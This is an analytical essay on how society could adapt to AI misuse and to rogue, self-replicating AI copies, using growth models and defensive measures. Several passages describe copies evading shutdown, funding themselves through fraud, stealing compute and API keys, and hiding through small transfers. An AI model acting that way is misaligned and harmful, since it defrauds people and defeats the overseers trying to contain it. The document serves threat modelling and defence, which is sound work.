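*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. It divides adaptive measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects.

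Email fraud is a useful example because it needs little computing power. *Small models, big threats* (2026) simulates an attacker who already has access to a company's email accounts and uses a language model to write to about 1,000 employees. Frauds of this general kind caused $2.9 billion in losses in 2023. At 50 tokens per second, a made-up but plausible speed, a gaming card could write a 300-token email to every employee in 100 minutes, without involving a cloud provider.

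Banks can help prevent such frauds by making it harder to open accounts for stolen money. Companies can protect themselves by confirming every change of payment details by phone, and fast procedures for recalling transfers can recover some of the losses. None of these measures depends on knowing which model wrote the email, so they work equally well against a closed model, a compact copy and a human fraudster.

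A society's preparedness is difficult to judge. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes defining the outcome that matters, identifying the capacities that should contribute to it, and then designing ways to measure those capacities. These measurements could show whether a country had used a buffer well, although a real attack might still expose weaknesses nobody had thought to measure.

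### Harms that adaptation handles badly

Adaptation works poorly when one successful attack can cause enormous harm. A company can survive many fraudulent emails, but an engineered pathogen can spread around the world from a single release. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) notes that COVID-19 was relatively mild, yet caused widespread harm despite safeguards. Vaccines and stockpiles take years to prepare, while the measured lags before capabilities spread are months.

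Adaptation also works poorly when victims can't defend themselves. DeepNude, a 2019 model that turned photographs of clothed people into fake nude images, was downloaded more than 100,000 times. *Small models, big threats* simulates a more recent version of this abuse, in which about 100,000 images are generated in a month. A single modern graphics card can manage that rate, which is one image every 26 seconds. Adaptation to this kind of abuse consists mostly of punishing offenders and removing the images afterwards.

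Toner also warns that new techniques could suddenly make models that have already spread much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. AI agents that post-train small models cheaply make this more likely, because anyone with a model's weights can apply a new technique to it. Several threats could also arrive at once, along with economic and political turmoil, and Toner is pessimistic about how society would cope. She is also much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that nobody controls.

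### Copies without an owner

METR described this second situation in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). Air and colleagues summarize the threat as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Grey and Segerie, who draw on METR's work, write that such agents would have to earn money, obtain computing power, install and maintain copies, and adapt when defenders respond.

Rogue copies could earn money through fraud. If they took 1% of the $2.9 billion mentioned above, they would have $29 million a year. At $1 to $2 an hour, that would pay to rent about 1,700 to 3,300 A100s year-round, each able to run a copy of Qwen3.6-27B. The copies would have to compete with human fraudsters, who can use the same models and already know how to launder money.

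Copies could also steal computing power. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, compare this to cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. They add that agents could use stolen API keys to run more agents without needing any weights. But the key's owner can cancel it, and the developer can block the account.

Kinniment and colleagues write that thousands or millions of copies with years of running time could spend their income on more copies, fine-tune themselves or train more advanced successors. At that scale, they add, even crude attacks could cause significant harm. Their definition of autonomous replication doesn't require a model to steal its own weights, because the weights may already have leaked. The same reasoning applies to open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

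Grey and Segerie add that copies better at hiding or earning money will outnumber the others, so a population could become harder to remove over time. This can only happen if the copies differ. Exact copies have the same weights, but their notes, instructions and software can vary, and some could fine-tune themselves.

There are also reasons to expect populations of copies to be small. In 2025, models still had trouble getting past identity checks and realistic security. Grey and Segerie also thought replication would require a model to handle tasks that take people weeks, while GPT-5 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take people 2 hours 17 minutes. METR has since put the figure for Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so this obstacle is shrinking.

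### A simple model of growth

Whether a population of copies grows depends on how fast the copies multiply and how fast defenders remove them:

N(t) = N₀ · e^((r − d)t)

N₀ is the number of copies at the start, N(t) is the number after t days, r is the number of new copies that each copy makes per day, and d is the fraction that disappears per day. If copies last 10 days on average, d is 1/10. The figures in the table are invented.

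| New copies per copy per day (r) | Average lifetime | Removal rate (d) | Result | 100 copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 days | 0.1 | doubles in about 7 days | 2,009 |
| 0.2 | 4 days | 0.25 | halves in about 14 days | 22 |
| 0.3 | 10 days | 0.1 | doubles in 3.5 days | 40,343 |
| 0.3 | 4 days | 0.25 | doubles in about 14 days | 448 |

With r = 0.2, a copy that lasts 10 days makes two new ones on average, while a copy that lasts 4 days makes 0.8. Defenders can therefore shrink the number of copies by keeping their average lifetime below 1/r, even if they can't find every copy at once. That limit is 5 days in the first two rows and 3.3 days in the last two.

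The experiments provide little evidence of the real value of r, because the researchers supplied targets that copies outside the laboratory would have to find for themselves. A copy in Air and colleagues' tests took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and about a third of the attempts with Qwen3.6-27B succeeded. If every copy always had another equally vulnerable server within reach, r would be between 8 and 16, and no realistic defence could remove copies that quickly.

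Available machines also limit growth. If only K machines can run a copy, free ones become harder to find as the population grows. A common way to represent this is

growth per day = r · N · (1 − N/K) − d · N

The population then levels off at K · (1 − d/r) if r is greater than d. With 10,000 suitable machines and the values in the first row, it would level off at 5,000 copies. Faster removal slows growth and lowers this limit.

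### When copies work together

Crawley and Tanaka use a similar model but let the agents collaborate. Suppose that a successful attempt to obtain machines adds κ new agents for every existing one, and that a fraction μ of the agents is lost during the time an attempt takes. The population grows if the chance of success exceeds μ/κ. For agents working alone, this chance doesn't depend on how many there are. For collaborating agents, the model assumes that it rises with their number N:

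p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) · (N / N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the chance of success measured with N_ref agents, and β describes how much agents gain from working together. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, β is 0.035, and a group needs a 20% chance of success to grow. A group of 16 would therefore shrink, but a group of more than about 463 would grow, even though the individual agents are no more capable.

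Fast removal would be especially valuable in such a case. If defenders raised the loss rate by half, growth would require a 30% chance of success. By the same formula, the critical number would rise from 463 to about 21,000. Defenders who got the population below the critical number could expect it to decline even if they missed some copies.

This is a toy theory, as Crawley and Tanaka say, and it doesn't show that any existing population is near such a threshold. It assumes that a larger group is no easier to detect, which seems doubtful. The published data on cyber tasks from OpenAI's multi-agent systems stop at 16 agents, while OpenAI used about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem. Crawley and Tanaka therefore want developers to test gradually larger groups in controlled environments before deploying them.

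### What smaller copies change

Making a model smaller probably affects K the most. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, so a frontier model of several terabytes needs several such servers, but a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits fits on one gaming graphics card. If a smaller model could run on a hundred times as many machines, the ceiling in the example would rise from 5,000 copies to 500,000.

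A smaller copy could raise or lower r. It transfers faster and has more possible hosts, but it may be worse at breaking into them. The effect on d is also uncertain. A 13.5 GB transfer attracts less attention than one of 119 GB, and most homes have no security staff watching for either. But people turn their computers off, and a gamer would notice a program that fills the graphics card's memory.

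The number of copies is also a poor measure of danger. For example, the 133,000 copies that could run on hijacked television boxes would have at most the combined computing power of about 40 H100s. A population like that could be a lasting nuisance but could do little difficult or fast work.

### Identity checks, takedowns and incident reports

Cloud providers can lower r by checking who rents their processors, and raise d by shutting down suspicious accounts. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends that providers cut off the hardware a model needs to spread, and that AI companies revoke access to models that cause an emergency. Identity checks are an obstacle for an AI agent with no identity documents, but it can get past them if a person lends or sells it an identity, or if it rents through a reseller of the kind that distillers have allegedly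 used. The checks don't cover hacked machines or processors that their users own.

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model's weights. Removal would stop an agent that needs to download them, but not one that copies the files from the machine it is already on. A takedown also leaves existing downloads in place, as the LLaMA leak showed, so it is most useful in the first hours, before many people have the file.

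Incident reports can help defenders find other copies and fix the flaw that the copies exploited. A self-replicating agent leaves signs such as large transfers, unusual processor use, new model-serving software and network scanning. But Air and colleagues' agents used at least four ways of moving the weights and set up each copy differently, so a description of one infected server may not match the next. A report of the exploited flaw is probably more useful, because fixing it lowers r for every copy that relies on it.

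On privately owned hardware, incident reporting works only if the owner notices the copy and wants to get rid of it. An internet provider might notice network scanning from an infected home computer and warn the customer. Someone who deliberately runs a dangerous model at home won't report it, and the model may produce no unusual traffic. In that case, the authorities have to investigate the harm itself, such as a fraud or an order for dangerous materials.

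### Drastic options against a rogue AI

Vermeer's preliminary RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), considers what governments could do if an AI system had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. It covers three options that one country could in principle carry out alone and at short notice: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI tools to fight the rogue system. Vermeer told Vox that people often suggest "wild options" as though they were viable.

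A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces a pulse that can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. The pulse would also damage hospitals, water supplies and the equipment that defenders need, and other countries might mistake the explosion for the start of a nuclear war. Equipment that was outside the affected area or adequately shielded would survive, and some of it might hold copies.

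An internet shutdown would stop copies from spreading to new machines and from earning money. It would also interrupt payments, supply chains and communication between defenders. Copies that hold their own weights would keep running and could start spreading again when the network returned.

Defensive AI tools would cause the least immediate disruption if they worked, since they could target the copies and leave other software alone. But they would need permission to act on a vast number of other people's machines. They might disable the wrong systems, and a tool that spreads by itself could become a second system that nobody controls.

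Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes matching the response to the severity of the incident. Mild cases call for closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, and more serious ones for cutting off networks or computing power. Only a threat to humanity's survival would justify shutting down critical infrastructure such as power supplies, because billions of people could lose access to life-sustaining equipment. He also distinguishes containing an AI system from removing it, because if dormant copies remain on scattered devices, lifting the containment measures brings back the original problem.

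Removing every copy of a small open-weight model is unrealistic, because thousands of people may have the same weights for harmless reasons. A weights file does nothing until a person or program runs it, so defenders can leave unused copies alone. They need to stop the running agents, remove the software that restarts them, and fix the flaws that let them spread.

Gruetzemacher recommends preparing in two ways. Engineers can harden systems in advance so that people can still regain control, for example by giving them a physical way to shut down energy infrastructure quickly. Governments can also prepare society for the side effects of containment with reserves of food and medicine and backup power supplies. These would reduce the harm from a shutdown, which would make leaders more willing to order one when necessary. The reserves would also help in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so governments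 don't need to agree on how likely a rogue AI is before paying for them.
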